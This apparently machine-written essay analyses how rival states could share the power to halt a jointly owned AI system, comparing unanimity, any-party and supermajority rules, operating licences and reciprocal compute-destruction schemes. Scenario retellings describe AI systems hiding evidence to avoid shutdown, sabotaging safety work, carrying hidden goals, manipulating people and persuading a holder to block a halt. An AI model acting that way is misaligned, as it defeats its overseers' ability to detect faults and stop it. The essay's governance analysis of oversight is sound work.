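# Shutdown authority over an AI system owned jointly by rival states

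## What is being halted, and what it means to hold the switch jointly

Shutdown authority is the power to decide that an AI system must stop. A single company or government that owns a system normally holds this power. Assigning it is harder when rival states jointly design, own and rely on an advanced AI system, because each state has reason to want a working switch but also to fear that a rival could use it.

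A *shared system* is an AI owned jointly by rival states. A *holder* is any state or body that has a say or a vote in the decision to halt it, or a key for doing so. A *halt* is any step that stops the system, from a short pause to the destruction of the machines it runs on. No states have yet built a shared system, so people's knowledge of how to govern one comes from scenarios, technical proposals, and older cases in which rivals shared control of something valuable or dangerous.

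### Why rivals might build one system

Two states racing to build the most capable AI each risk the other getting there first. A treaty limiting development on both sides would slow the race but leave two separate programmes in place, and each side could gain by cheating. A single successor, built by both states and running in both countries, would replace those programmes.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a case of this kind. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. In one of its two endings, the race continues. Both countries have AI systems beyond human ability by 2028, and both fill their arsenals with weapons that those systems designed. In 2029 the two governments agree to stop the build-up and replace both AIs with a common successor, Consensus-1. The American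 and Chinese AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware together, and program it to want both countries to flourish. America then replaces its old chips under international monitoring.

A side note in the scenario explains why such a deal might hold. It first requires an AI that reliably carries out a compromise or obeys a treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this impossible today, but expect it to be easy once researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The deal also requires a safe changeover, in which each side checks that the other is replacing its old system. Cheating gets harder as the replacement advances. A state that reneges when it is 30 percent complete has to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already runs the treaty-bound AI, plus all of its rival's infrastructure. Either state could still hide a data centre, but once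 the new system runs on most of that state's infrastructure, the system will be tasked with finding the hidden site.

All of this depends on the new system being what its owners think it is, and in the story it is not. Both parent AIs had acquired goals their makers never intended, and they negotiated a compromise between those goals. Consensus-1 inherits them. It behaves well for months while public trust grows, then in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

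A story cannot show how likely any of this is, but this one illustrates a risk built into the settlement. While two AIs compete, each government can at least hope that its own system will expose or resist the other. After the merger, the same system runs everywhere, so a single fault affects both countries at once, and the owners' ability to stop the system is the main check left.

The argument for keeping that check is that the alternatives are poor. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reported on a letter sent to the prime minister by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In the letter, dated November 29, 2026, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model always does what its developers want. They also saw no reliable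 evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. If that is still true when rivals build a shared system, they will be relying on a system they cannot be fully sure will do what they want.

Joint ownership adds the risk that the system will work well for one owner and against another, either through an accident of training or because one side secretly built something into the design. A shared system can therefore endanger all its owners or only one. If it endangers only one, that owner alone has a motive to ask for a halt, and the others may honestly see nothing wrong.

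A shutdown switch is of little use if its holders never learn that they should use it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Agent-5, OpenBrain's last model before the merger, works out what evidence would make its overseers stop it and makes sure none appears. The switch is most useful early on, while people can still inspect the system and manage without it.

Doing without the shared system could become difficult. In the scenario, officials come to depend on Agent-5 for advice, and the army depends on it for weapons. A shared system might also enforce the peace. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a 2026 scenario that reworks *AI 2027* with more competing companies, includes a system called Consensus-1. A reader commenting on LessWrong, an online forum, describes it as the enforcer of a treaty that limits one AI to 25 percent of the resources in space and another to 50 percent,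 with robotic police to back the limits. Halting Consensus-1 would also suspend enforcement of the treaty.

### Four kinds of halt

Halts differ in how easily the holders can undo them.

A pause stops the computation but leaves the chips and the model's weights intact. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Engineers could restart the system quickly, and while it was paused, investigators could examine it in the state in which it went wrong.

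An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission that the chips need to keep working. If the holders don't renew it, the system stops. This is technically about as reversible as a pause, but it may be harder to reverse politically because the system stays off until enough holders sign again.

Deletion erases the weights. If the owners kept a backup, deletion amounts to a long pause. Otherwise, they have to train a new model, which is expensive and not guaranteed to produce the same one. Deletion also has to reach every copy, which is hard to ensure if the system may have copied itself.

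Destroying the hardware is the hardest form of shutdown to undo. Replacing a large data centre requires new chips, buildings and a power supply, and whatever else ran on the same machines is lost too.

The gentler halts therefore do less harm when they are a mistake, but they leave more of the system in place. A dangerous model that is paused is still in storage, where a holder or a thief might restart it. A pause can also do lasting harm even if the system comes back intact. If hospitals or air defences depend on the system, an hour without it can do damage that restarting it won't repair.

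### Missed halts and false halts

Holders can fail to stop a dangerous system (a *missed halt*) or stop a sound one (a *false halt*). A false halt can be deliberate as well as mistaken, since a holder may know the system is sound and stop it anyway to hurt a rival or extract a concession.

*AI 2027* describes a close decision of this sort within one country. An oversight committee of company and government representatives must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4, the predecessor of Agent-5. Tools that read the model's internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. Researchers have also found that adding random noise to the model improves its work on some safety tasks, as though it had been sabotaging them. But the tools are known for false alarms, the rest of the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind. The committee votes six to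 four to keep using Agent-4.

In the story this is a missed halt, because Agent-4 is working against its makers. The same evidence could have come from a sound model with faulty monitors, and stopping that model would have been a false halt that gave a competitor the lead. The members could not be sure which case they were in. The number of votes required for a halt decided the outcome. Four of the ten members wanted to stop, so a rule allowing any four to halt the model would have stopped it.

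### Counting requests and counting signatures

Let *n* be the number of holders and *m* the number who must ask before the system halts. This is an *m-of-n rule*, and the main candidates are settings of *m*:

- Unanimity rule: *n* of *n* holders must ask.
- Any-party rule: 1 of *n* holders must ask.
- Supermajority rule: *m* of *n* holders must ask, where *m* is more than half of *n* but less than all of it. (A version with weighted votes counts votes in place of holders.)

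A threshold key can enforce any of these settings. It is a cryptographic key split among the holders so that a set number of them must cooperate to use it.

Every set of votes that reaches a high threshold also reaches a lower one. If the holders' votes stay the same, raising the threshold *m* therefore leads to the same number of false halts or fewer, and the same number of missed halts or more. Lowering *m* does the reverse, so no change to *m* can reduce both errors at once. In practice, holders may vote differently once the rule changes, which makes the size of the trade-off hard to estimate.

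The rule can also run the other way round. Instead of counting requests to stop, the designers can make the system depend on fresh signatures to continue. Say it needs *r* signatures out of *n*. If *k* holders refuse to sign, at most *n* − *k* signatures remain. The system stops when that number falls below *r*:

*n* − *k* < *r*, which is the same as *k* > *n* − *r*.

Since *k* is a whole number, the smallest group that can force a stop has *n* − *r* + 1 members. Hence

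*m* = *n* − *r* + 1.

Suppose there are five holders and the system needs four signatures to run. It keeps running if one holder refuses, but stops if two refuse, because only three signatures remain. This matches the formula, which gives 5 − 4 + 1 = 2.

The table shows how many holders it takes to halt the system for each number of signatures needed to run it.

| Signatures needed to run (*r*) | 2 holders | 3 holders | 5 holders |
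|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (unanimity) | 3 (unanimity) | 5 (unanimity) |
| 2 | 1 (any-party) | 2 (supermajority) | 4 (supermajority) |
| 3 | – | 1 (any-party) | 3 (supermajority) |
| 4 | – | – | 2 (a minority can halt) |
| 5 | – | – | 1 (any-party) |

The column for two holders is the most likely to mislead a negotiator. "Both governments must sign" is a unanimity rule for running the system but an any-party rule for halting it, because either government can stop the system by withholding its signature. If one signature is enough to run the system, halting it requires both governments to withhold theirs, which is the unanimity rule. A treaty that requires "joint consent" without specifying whether that means consent to run the system or to halt it could therefore be read in two opposite ways.

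Two holders with equal votes have only two options: either one can halt the system alone, or both must agree. A supermajority rule needs a third holder or unequal votes, so rivals who dislike both options have to admit another party or find some other way to change how votes are counted.

The formula treats a refusal to sign as equivalent to a request to halt, which holds only while every holder is in contact and acting on purpose. Suppose a cable failure cuts off two capitals in the five-holder system. If the system needs four signatures to run, it stops, although nobody wanted it to. If it instead halts when two of the five ask, it keeps running, and any two of the three capitals still connected can stop it. The designs also restart differently. A system that needs *r* signatures to run needs the same *r* to resume, so if two governments must both sign, whichever one stopped the system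 can keep it stopped. A system that counts requests to halt needs a separate rule for restarting.

Both designs assume that the formal rule matches what the holders can physically do. In *AI 2027* the replacement chips run in each country's own data centres. A government can cut the power to buildings on its own soil whatever the treaty says, so each owner can probably always stop its own part of the system. Stopping the part across the border is harder. Holding the switch jointly therefore means that each holder has some ability to stop the part in the other's territory and is restrained from acting alone where the rule forbids it. Expiring licences and split keys are one way to do both. The AI 2040 plan relies on the first, letting the United States and China each disable the other's new AI data centres.

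### The diplomatic position in late 2026

The United States and China, the two governments most likely to own such a system, have started talking about AI again. They agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). A first session took place in September as part of the trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two sides set up a standing dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also reported an agreement to open a communication channel for AI incidents.

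That channel is the closest item on the agenda to shared control, but it is still some way off. It would let one government warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models, though it would not give the recipient power to stop anything. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

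Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump spoke against global rules for AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety and for human control of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). But the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both leaders want humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Each country could follow this principle and still keep sole control of its own systems.

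On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. The first comes closest to a right to halt, but does not settle who may step in when several states own the system and disagree.

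No jointly held switch exists, and no published plan for these talks includes one. Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and Britain's AI Security Institute has promised to publish details of new international standards before then.

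## The case for halting only when all owners agree

The strongest defence of the unanimity rule is that an unjustified halt could be a disaster. Once factories, hospitals and armies in several countries run on the same system, any owner that can stop it alone can cripple its rivals whenever it likes. The unanimity rule prevents this by letting each owner veto a halt.

### How much harm a false halt could do

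No economy runs on a shared system yet, so the best guide is the debate over *AI 2040*, a plan published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* gives the United States and China power over each other's data centres. It calls this power mutually assured compute destruction.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) describes the economic costs of carrying out this threat as "certain and enormous". To stop the target from soon rebuilding, the attacker would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centres, and with them most of the physical economy. This estimate assumes the harshest kind of halt, in a future where AI runs most of industry. A pause would cost much less, but pausing a shared system would disrupt every owner at once, perhaps with no other system able to take over the work.

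A holder might also use such a switch for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), another critique, gives two examples. China might decide that its economy depends less on AI chips than America's does, and cripple both countries' computing to gain an advantage. Or an unstable American president might trigger the destruction. The critique adds that radar can show whether missiles are in the air, whereas a warning about AI would rest on the judgement of experts who often disagree. A government whose rival had just stopped the system would therefore struggle to tell a sincere alarm from an attack. A unanimity rule would avoid this problem, because the system could not be stopped without that government's agreement.

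The same essay suggests why unanimity might make a treaty easier to sign. If either side could shut the system down alone, leaders would be weighing a vague risk from AI against a definite new power for their greatest rival. Requiring unanimity removes that power. Unanimity is also familiar to diplomats. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) cites a database of international environmental regimes in which unanimity or consensus made up 79 percent of the decision rules that states used in practice.

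### An argument from constitutional theory

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Rule of Unanimity*, defend unanimity in more general terms. They ask which voting rule people would choose before knowing which side of future disputes they will be on. Only unanimity guarantees that no decision leaves a member worse off without compensation, a loss they call an external cost. In their example, owners who drill into the same underground oil pool might all gain from a limit on total output, but if a majority sets the individual quotas, an owner with more modern equipment may get a quota that suits it badly. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they explain that at the other extreme, when any one member can act for the whole group, each must expect many decisions that harm it.

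The argument for unanimity holds only if reaching agreement takes no time or effort. Buchanan and Tullock accept that it takes both, and that the burden grows quickly as more members have to agree, which is why they allow other rules. When the owners are bargaining over whether to halt a system that may be dangerous, the system also stays on until they agree.

Rae makes a deeper objection in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, arguing that a universal right of consent is impossible because nobody can escape being vulnerable to the authority of others. For example, if every owner must consent before a shared system is halted, a worried owner has to live with a running system to which it no longer consents until the others agree to stop it.

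### A licence that any one state can renew

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a concrete version of the unanimity rule. A flexHEG, or flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a proposed tamper-resistant processor on AI chips that would enforce rules agreed among several states. It could require a chip to have a current operating licence. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of a set of major states could be enough, so disabling a device would require all of them to refuse to sign. In the earlier formula, *r* = 1, so *m* = *n*.

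The proposal to let any one major state license the use of AI chips is meant to protect against abuse. A worldwide scheme for controlling the chips would give great power to the governments in charge, which might use it for their own ends. Licences are especially open to abuse because a government can deny one to a particular user, whereas a general rule binds everyone. Under the proposal, a government that wants to punish a company or a smaller country by denying it a licence must persuade all the other major states to deny it too.

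The proposal covers the devices of any actor, and major powers could plausibly agree to cut off a terrorist group. Agreeing to halt a shared system would be harder, because the states that sign the licences would also own it and rely on it. Any one of them could keep the system running for as long as it wanted.

One signature is also enough to restart the system, so a halt lasts only while every holder refuses to sign. A holder could agree to the halt in public and keep signing in secret. Aarne and Petrie describe this risk for a related mechanism, in which a single state can extend the rules already on the chips. That state might approve stricter rules with the others, then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. To make a halt last, the owners could count requests to halt instead of licences, and require unanimous consent to restart.

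### The least worried holder decides

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every approver (a major state or a group of states) must sign each new rule on the chips. They argue that a new restriction then reflects real international consensus about a risk, and that no single group can use the rules to advance its political goals. A larger and more varied set of approvers strengthens this protection.

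The drawback of requiring every owner to agree is that the owner most willing to take risks sets the level of risk for everyone. A larger group of owners is likely to include one who tolerates even more risk. It will also take longer to agree, which could be a serious problem when AI is changing quickly.

Although Aarne and Petrie are writing about new rules, the same reasoning applies to a halt. Suppose all the holders see the same evidence and agree that the probability that the system is dangerous is *p*. Holder *i* asks for a halt once *p* reaches its own threshold, *t*ᵢ. Under unanimity, the system stops only when

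*p* ≥ max(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ).

If three holders have danger thresholds of 10, 30 and 60 percent, the system stops at 60 percent. A fourth holder with a threshold of 40 percent changes nothing, but one with a threshold of 80 percent raises the stopping point to 80 percent. No new holder can lower it. The holders will also read the evidence differently, so the last one to ask for a halt may be unusually tolerant of risk or just hard to convince.

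Political scientists call this pattern the law of the least ambitious program, which Arild Underdal formulated in 1980. As Hovi and Sprinz explain, it predicts that when all the important parties must agree, they will do only what the least enthusiastic one accepts. The law assumes that each state cares only about its own gains and losses.

That assumption matters if the shared system endangers only one owner. A state that benefits from a flaw in the system, or that planted it, has good reason to refuse a halt. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar danger with rules on chips. A state that had secretly found a way around the rules could refuse to sign any changes, leaving its rivals bound by restrictions it had escaped. They think even the possibility could make such an agreement unacceptable to many key states.

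### How many holders can block a halt

The main objection to unanimity is that a single holder can keep a dangerous system running. The count works as it did for withheld signatures: under an *m*-of-*n* rule, the smallest group that can block a halt by refusing to ask for it has

*n* − *m* + 1

members. Under unanimity *m* equals *n*, and the answer is one. (Aarne and Petrie put the votes needed to block a decision at *n* − *k*, where *k* is the number needed to pass it. This is one too few: if three votes out of five are needed, two refusals still leave three.)

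The table shows the figures for five holders.

| Holders needed to halt the system (*m*) | Holders needed to block a halt |
|---|---|
| 5 (unanimity) | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 1 (any-party) | 5 |

The trade-off between false and missed halts also applies to the number of holders someone would have to win over, because the two numbers in each row add up to *n* + 1 (six here). Under unanimity, someone would have to win over all five holders to stop a sound system, but only one to keep a dangerous system running.

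That holder might be mistaken, or someone might have bribed its officials, or the AI itself might have persuaded them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) mentions an incident at Anthropic in July 2026 in which AI agents manipulated people to get what they needed. Winning over a government would be much harder than manipulating a few individuals. But under unanimity the system would need only one government on its side, and could concentrate on the one easiest to influence. It would not have to convince that government that it was safe, because a holder that is unsure and wants another month of study blocks the halt for that month.

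Under the licence version, an attacker with a single stolen signing key could keep the system running after every government had agreed to stop it, without having to persuade anyone.

### How defenders of unanimity could reply

One remedy is for the owners to agree in advance on what would justify a halt. *Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes *AI 2040* for having no procedures for settling disputes before one state destroys the other's computing, and cites the World Trade Organization's system for resolving trade disputes as an example of what agreements normally provide. The essay does not propose criteria for a unanimous halt, so the following proposal is an inference from its argument. A treaty could list specific findings, such as evidence that the system had copied itself to outside machines, and every owner would promise to ask for a halt if joint inspectors confirmed one of them. A government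 could still refuse, but it would be openly breaking its promise.

Buchanan and Tullock help explain why states might accept such limits. People who do not know which side of a future dispute they will be on may all agree to a rule that can later bind them against their will. Aarne and Petrie likewise think states might accept a supermajority rule if they were unsure enough about who would be outvoted. But the United States and China already know a good deal about where their interests differ. The essay's author doubts that any procedure would be acceptable to both.

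The criteria would also be hard to write. Aarne and Petrie warn that automatic rules would have to cover technology that even its developers do not fully understand. If the owners made the halt automatic once inspectors confirmed a finding, a holder could no longer break its promise, but the inspectors would then make the real decision. The owners would have given their unanimous consent in the treaty, and no single government could block a later halt.

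Another reply is that worried owners could pay a reluctant one to agree to a halt. Hovi and Sprinz note that side payments can change a reluctant state's position even under unanimity. They describe negotiations in the 1980s over a European directive on large combustion plants, where Britain was the least willing party. Other countries compensated Britain's former allies, and Britain, now isolated, eventually made concessions.

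Buchanan and Tullock's account of compensation explains when owners who want a halt could pay a reluctant owner to agree. Suppose a halt is worth $50 billion to the worried owners and would cost the reluctant one $20 billion. Any payment between those amounts leaves both sides better off. Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest that a state that is behind in AI could offer the leader concessions to join an agreement.

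Payments might secure an emergency halt, but this is an inference from these cases and a less promising use of payments. Bargaining takes time, and an owner that knows its consent is essential can pretend to be less worried than it is to raise the price. Buchanan and Tullock's *The Costs of Decision-Making* discusses this kind of haggling and suggests that people may look for ways to avoid it. The owners could reduce it by setting up a compensation fund when they build the system, with fixed payments for losses during a halt. That would help with an owner concerned mainly about the cost, but probably not with one that the AI had persuaded to oppose a halt or that hoped to gain from its rival's danger.

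Defenders could also propose letting each owner stop using the system while the others carry on. This too is an inference, though Aarne and Petrie suggest something similar with their "baseline ruleset", a restricted set of computations that chips could always perform. A state that disliked a new rule could fall back on this baseline instead of needing a veto. Similarly, an owner that had lost confidence in the shared system could disconnect its ministries, power grid and armed forces without halting the system for the others.

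The right to disconnect would be most useful against a system that gave one owner bad advice or ran that owner's services badly. To use it, the owner would need older systems and trained staff ready to take over. The owner would also lose the system's help while its rivals kept it, so a government might judge leaving to be more dangerous than staying. Disconnecting would give little protection against a system that could do harm across borders. The biological weapons in *AI 2027* would be just as deadly in a country that had stopped using the system.

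## The case for letting any owner halt the system

A shared system that goes badly wrong could harm every country at once. The argument for the any-party rule is that, because all the owners bear this risk, the system should run only while they all accept it. Each owner consents by continuing to sign the operating licence and withdraws consent by refusing to sign. In the earlier formula, *r* = *n*, so *m* = 1. This avoids the problem Rae saw in unanimity, because a worried owner no longer has to live with a running system until its rivals agree to stop it.

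### Consent to keep running

In Aarne and Petrie's design, the rules on a flexHEG chip expire after a set period, for example three months, and the chip locks down if nobody installs new ones. Every approver must sign the new rules, so a single approver could stop the whole AI industry by refusing. Aarne and Petrie mostly treat this as a danger, because one state could use it to extract concessions. But they also consider "embracing veto power", which would mean that AI development goes ahead only with the consent of all the major stakeholders. They say people could see this requirement as justified, since the consequences would be global and might threaten humanity's existence.

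Rae's point also applies to an owner whose hospitals rely on the system, since that owner never consented to a halt imposed by a nervous rival. No rule can satisfy both owners, so a defender of the any-party rule has to explain why the worried one should get its way. The best reason is that the owners can restart the system after a pause but can't undo a catastrophe. That reason is weaker once hospitals and power grids depend on the system, because even a pause can do lasting harm.

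Aarne and Petrie think a veto would be more feasible if states could tell the chips used for AI research apart from the chips that run finished AI, especially in critical services. The veto would cover only the research chips, and baseline rules would prevent anyone from using the others for research. In a shared system, any owner could then block the next version while hospitals kept using the current one. This would not help if the current version was already faulty, so the owners would still need a rule for halting it.

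The any-party rule hands the decision to the most worried owner. If the holders again agree on the probability of danger *p*, the system stops once *p* reaches the lowest of their thresholds:

*p* ≥ min(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ).

The three holders with thresholds of 10, 30 and 60 percent now stop the system at 10 percent instead of 60. Adding a holder can lower the stopping point but can't raise it.

### Leverage for the state that is behind

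Aarne and Petrie also describe a veto for states that keep separate AI industries. Each bloc of states could disable much of the other blocs' AI computing by withholding operating licences. A narrower version would let a bloc veto only new kinds of training run or large new deployments of existing models, but Aarne and Petrie expect this version to be harder to build.

The veto is meant to give states that are behind in AI the bargaining power to press the leading states to slow down or share their technology. Blocs would probably not use it regularly.

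Without such leverage, a state that is falling behind has a reason to use force. Aarne and Petrie point out that a country with a strong military and weak AI may feel pressure to use its military advantage while it still has one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that relies on this kind of force, called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI. Aarne and Petrie present their veto as a less violent variant. If the major powers can already wreck one another's AI projects, a licence adds little to their power, and they can use it without bombing their rivals.

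The leading state gives up the most. Aarne and Petrie expect it to prefer a narrower promise, such as not to develop technology that undermines other countries' nuclear deterrents, because it could then keep its lead. States that are behind have reason to refuse, because they might be too far behind to object by the time someone invents a weapon that nobody foresaw.

A simple model in the same work suggests why a leader might accept limits anyway. Two blocs can keep an agreement, or one can break it and restart the race. Suppose a bloc values winning the race 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power. In the simplest version, it puts no value on losing or on a catastrophe that ruins both sides. If the first bloc to cheat wins with probability *w*, and the race ends in catastrophe with probability *c*, cheating pays only when

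(1 − *c*) × *w* × 1.5 > 1.

With *w* at 75 percent, *c* must be below about 11 percent. This is close to Aarne and Petrie's result that a perceived risk of around 10 percent could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement.

A veto could reduce the advantage of cheating first, because the other bloc could switch off the cheater's chips. In the same calculation, if *w* falls to 50 percent, the left side is at most 0.75, and cheating isn't worthwhile even when the race carries no risk of catastrophe. This assumes that the switch works and that the cheater expects its rival to use it.

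Aarne and Petrie think such vetoes could eventually lead to something close to a shared international AI project. States that already need one another's permission to run their chips have less to lose by building one system together.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project worked out a scheme of reciprocal vetoes in *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that the authors who gave estimates put the chance of something like this at between 3 and 15 percent.

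The deal assumes that neither government trusts the other. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains that the two would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that both sides can audit. The data centres would remain separate, and each country would keep its own AI industry but could shut off the other's new computing. Mutually assured compute destruction is therefore the closest published design to an any-party rule between these two rivals, though it is not a rule for halting a shared system.

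The plan includes the switches because it slows AI research while both countries go on building data centres. If the deal collapsed, the race would resume with far more computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, said in a summer 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that a country a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

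Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, uses the project's own estimates to calculate how much faster a runaway race, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would be if it started later. Under these estimates, computing grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes the race about five times as fast. The race would therefore be about 25 times (5²) as fast in 2033 and 625 times (5⁴) as fast in 2040. A race that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040.

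The remedy is to destroy whatever the two countries have built since the deal, which would put them back roughly where they started. The scheme has three parts:

1. Chips need a code from the rival. American chips stop working unless they keep receiving coded messages from China, and Chinese chips need messages from the United States. Either country can disable the other's new data centres by no longer sending them.
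2. Data centres stand where the rival can reach them. The United States builds its new ones in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its new ones in Canada.
3. If the deal breaks down, each country moves to seize the other's data centres. Kokotajlo expects the people inside to wreck their own chips before the rival can capture them, so that nobody ends up with the computing.

Kokotajlo recommends using both codes and locations, though he thinks either might be enough. Governments may worry that someone could hack the codes or hide a backdoor in the chips. A data centre's location is a cruder safeguard but harder to fake. It also affects how violent a halt would be. If the American data centres were in Northern Virginia, China would have to fire missiles at the outskirts of Washington to destroy them, which could start a world war. Seizing a site in Mongolia would be less likely to start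 one, although Kokotajlo accepts that it still might.

Aarne and Petrie suggest another protection against backdoors. A chip could carry two security processors, one made by each bloc, and lock down whenever their outputs differ. Either processor could then stop the chip, just as any owner could halt the system under an any-party rule. The second processor would raise costs, perhaps from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price.

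Kokotajlo describes three ways the deal could fail. One country might start a runaway race and ignore every warning. The two countries might stop letting each other see what their data centres are doing. Or they might fall out over something unrelated, such as a war over Taiwan.

Most disputes would be settled without anyone halting the system. The plan in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes one in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new abilities after its release. This alarms American regulators, who rely on testing a model before anyone uses it, but Chinese regulators see no problem. The US president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The shutdown switches are only part of the background to the bargaining, much as Aarne and Petrie expect their own veto to be.

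### Why the button should be expensive

The plan is meant to make pressing the button hurt the country that presses it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that there are two extremes to avoid. If neither country could destroy the other's computing, one of them could do something extremely threatening and get away with it. If a government could destroy the other's computing with little harm to its own country, it could threaten to do so over a tariff. If pressing the button would badly hurt its own country, a government will press it only to prevent something it fears even more. He accepts that the harm would be huge, and counts this in the plan's favour.

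The thresholds from earlier make the effect easy to see. Let *H*ᵢ be what a halt costs holder *i*, and *D*ᵢ the damage the holder expects if the system is dangerous and keeps running. If a halt removes the danger, pressing is worthwhile when *p* × *D*ᵢ is more than *H*ᵢ, so the holder's threshold is

*t*ᵢ = *H*ᵢ / *D*ᵢ.

Suppose a government fears that the system will cause $50 trillion of damage. If a halt would cost the government $2 trillion, it halts the system once the probability of that damage reaches 4 percent. If a halt would cost $10 trillion, it waits until the probability reaches 20 percent. A high cost prevents frivolous halts that the rule would otherwise allow, but it also delays justified ones, and Davidson doubts that anyone would halt the system.

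### Two switches or one

In *AI 2040*, a country that orders a shutdown first keeps its own data centres running until the rival retaliates. If its computing is worth *L* and it expects retaliation with probability *q*, its expected loss is *q* × *L*. In a shared system, a country that orders a shutdown stops its own services immediately, so it loses all of *L*.

With *L* at $10 trillion, feared damage of $50 trillion and an even chance of retaliation, a government with a separate system would press the switch once the probability of that damage reached 10 percent, while an owner of a shared system would wait until 20 percent. Sharing the system therefore provides some protection against abuse of the switch, even without a threat of retaliation. That protection weakens if the halt is less damaging. A week's pause of a shared system would cost much less than the destruction of every new data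 centre, so an owner might ask for one on weaker evidence or over a smaller grievance.

An owner that halts the system suffers from the disruption right away, so its rivals have some reason to believe that its alarm is sincere. They have less reason if the owner has quietly prepared a substitute, such as older AI systems kept in reserve, or if its economy relies less on the shared system, because it then loses less from a halt.

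The other owners couldn't respond to such a halt with one of their own. If rival states have separate data centres, a state whose computing is switched off can switch off the attacker's. Once a shared system has stopped, there is no second system to switch off, so an owner that wants to retaliate has to turn to trade sanctions, cyberattacks or armed force, the forms of escalation that a non-violent switch was supposed to avoid.

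Davidson's figures show that the losses could be unequal even if both sides lose everything they have built. In the 2040 scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing and China has 20 percent. Both also keep some older computing in storage, beyond the reach of the switches, of which the United States holds 80 percent and China 8 percent. Mutual destruction would therefore increase the American advantage from less than two to one to ten to one. If the owners of a shared system kept similar reserves, a halt would leave China much worse off than the United States, whichever of them ordered it.

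A shared off switch is also of little use against cheating outside the system. In *AI 2040*, if China breaks the deal, the United States can destroy the data centres China would use to race ahead. If the two countries instead shared one system and China secretly built another, halting the shared system would deprive the United States of its own services and leave the secret system running, possibly as the most capable one in the world. Letting any owner halt the system protects each owner from faults in it, but the owners need some other way to deter secret projects.

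Any owner's halt must also stop the whole system. Suppose each country hosts half of the system, and each half has its own licence. Either government could refuse to sign for the half across the border while continuing to sign for the half at home. That would return the two countries to having separate data centres, each of which the other could shut down. A single licence for all the chips would prevent this, because an owner couldn't stop its rival's half without stopping its own. Placing each half within easy reach of the rival's army wouldn't give the same protection, because an owner could destroy one half and keep the other.

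### When a third power catches up

Reciprocal switches are simplest with two countries. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson asks what happens when Europe catches up with the leaders. Some of its data centres would presumably be placed within reach of the United States, and others within reach of China. The United States could then no longer destroy all of Europe's computing by itself, and would have to trust China, its main rival, to destroy the rest. China and Europe could even race to superintelligence together, and the United States would be unable to stop them.

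This problem is likely because the plan is meant to spread advanced AI widely. By 2040, countries other than the United States and China have 45 percent of the world's computing power, yet in Alexander's account they join the deal as observers with almost no vote.

A third power is easier to accommodate with codes than with geography. Few sites are equally exposed to the American and Chinese armies, but a European chip could require messages from both Washington and Beijing, so that either could stop it. With *n* powers, each power's chips would need codes from the other *n* − 1. The United States would then rely on codes alone to halt any European data centre its forces couldn't reach. Kokotajlo added geography to the scheme because governments might not trust the codes.

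A shared system avoids most of this difficulty. Europe would become a third owner and add its signature to the same licence. The United States could still halt the system by withholding its own signature, without relying on China or Europe to act. But one more government could then halt the system for everyone, and if Europe was the most worried of the three, the system would stop at Europe's threshold.

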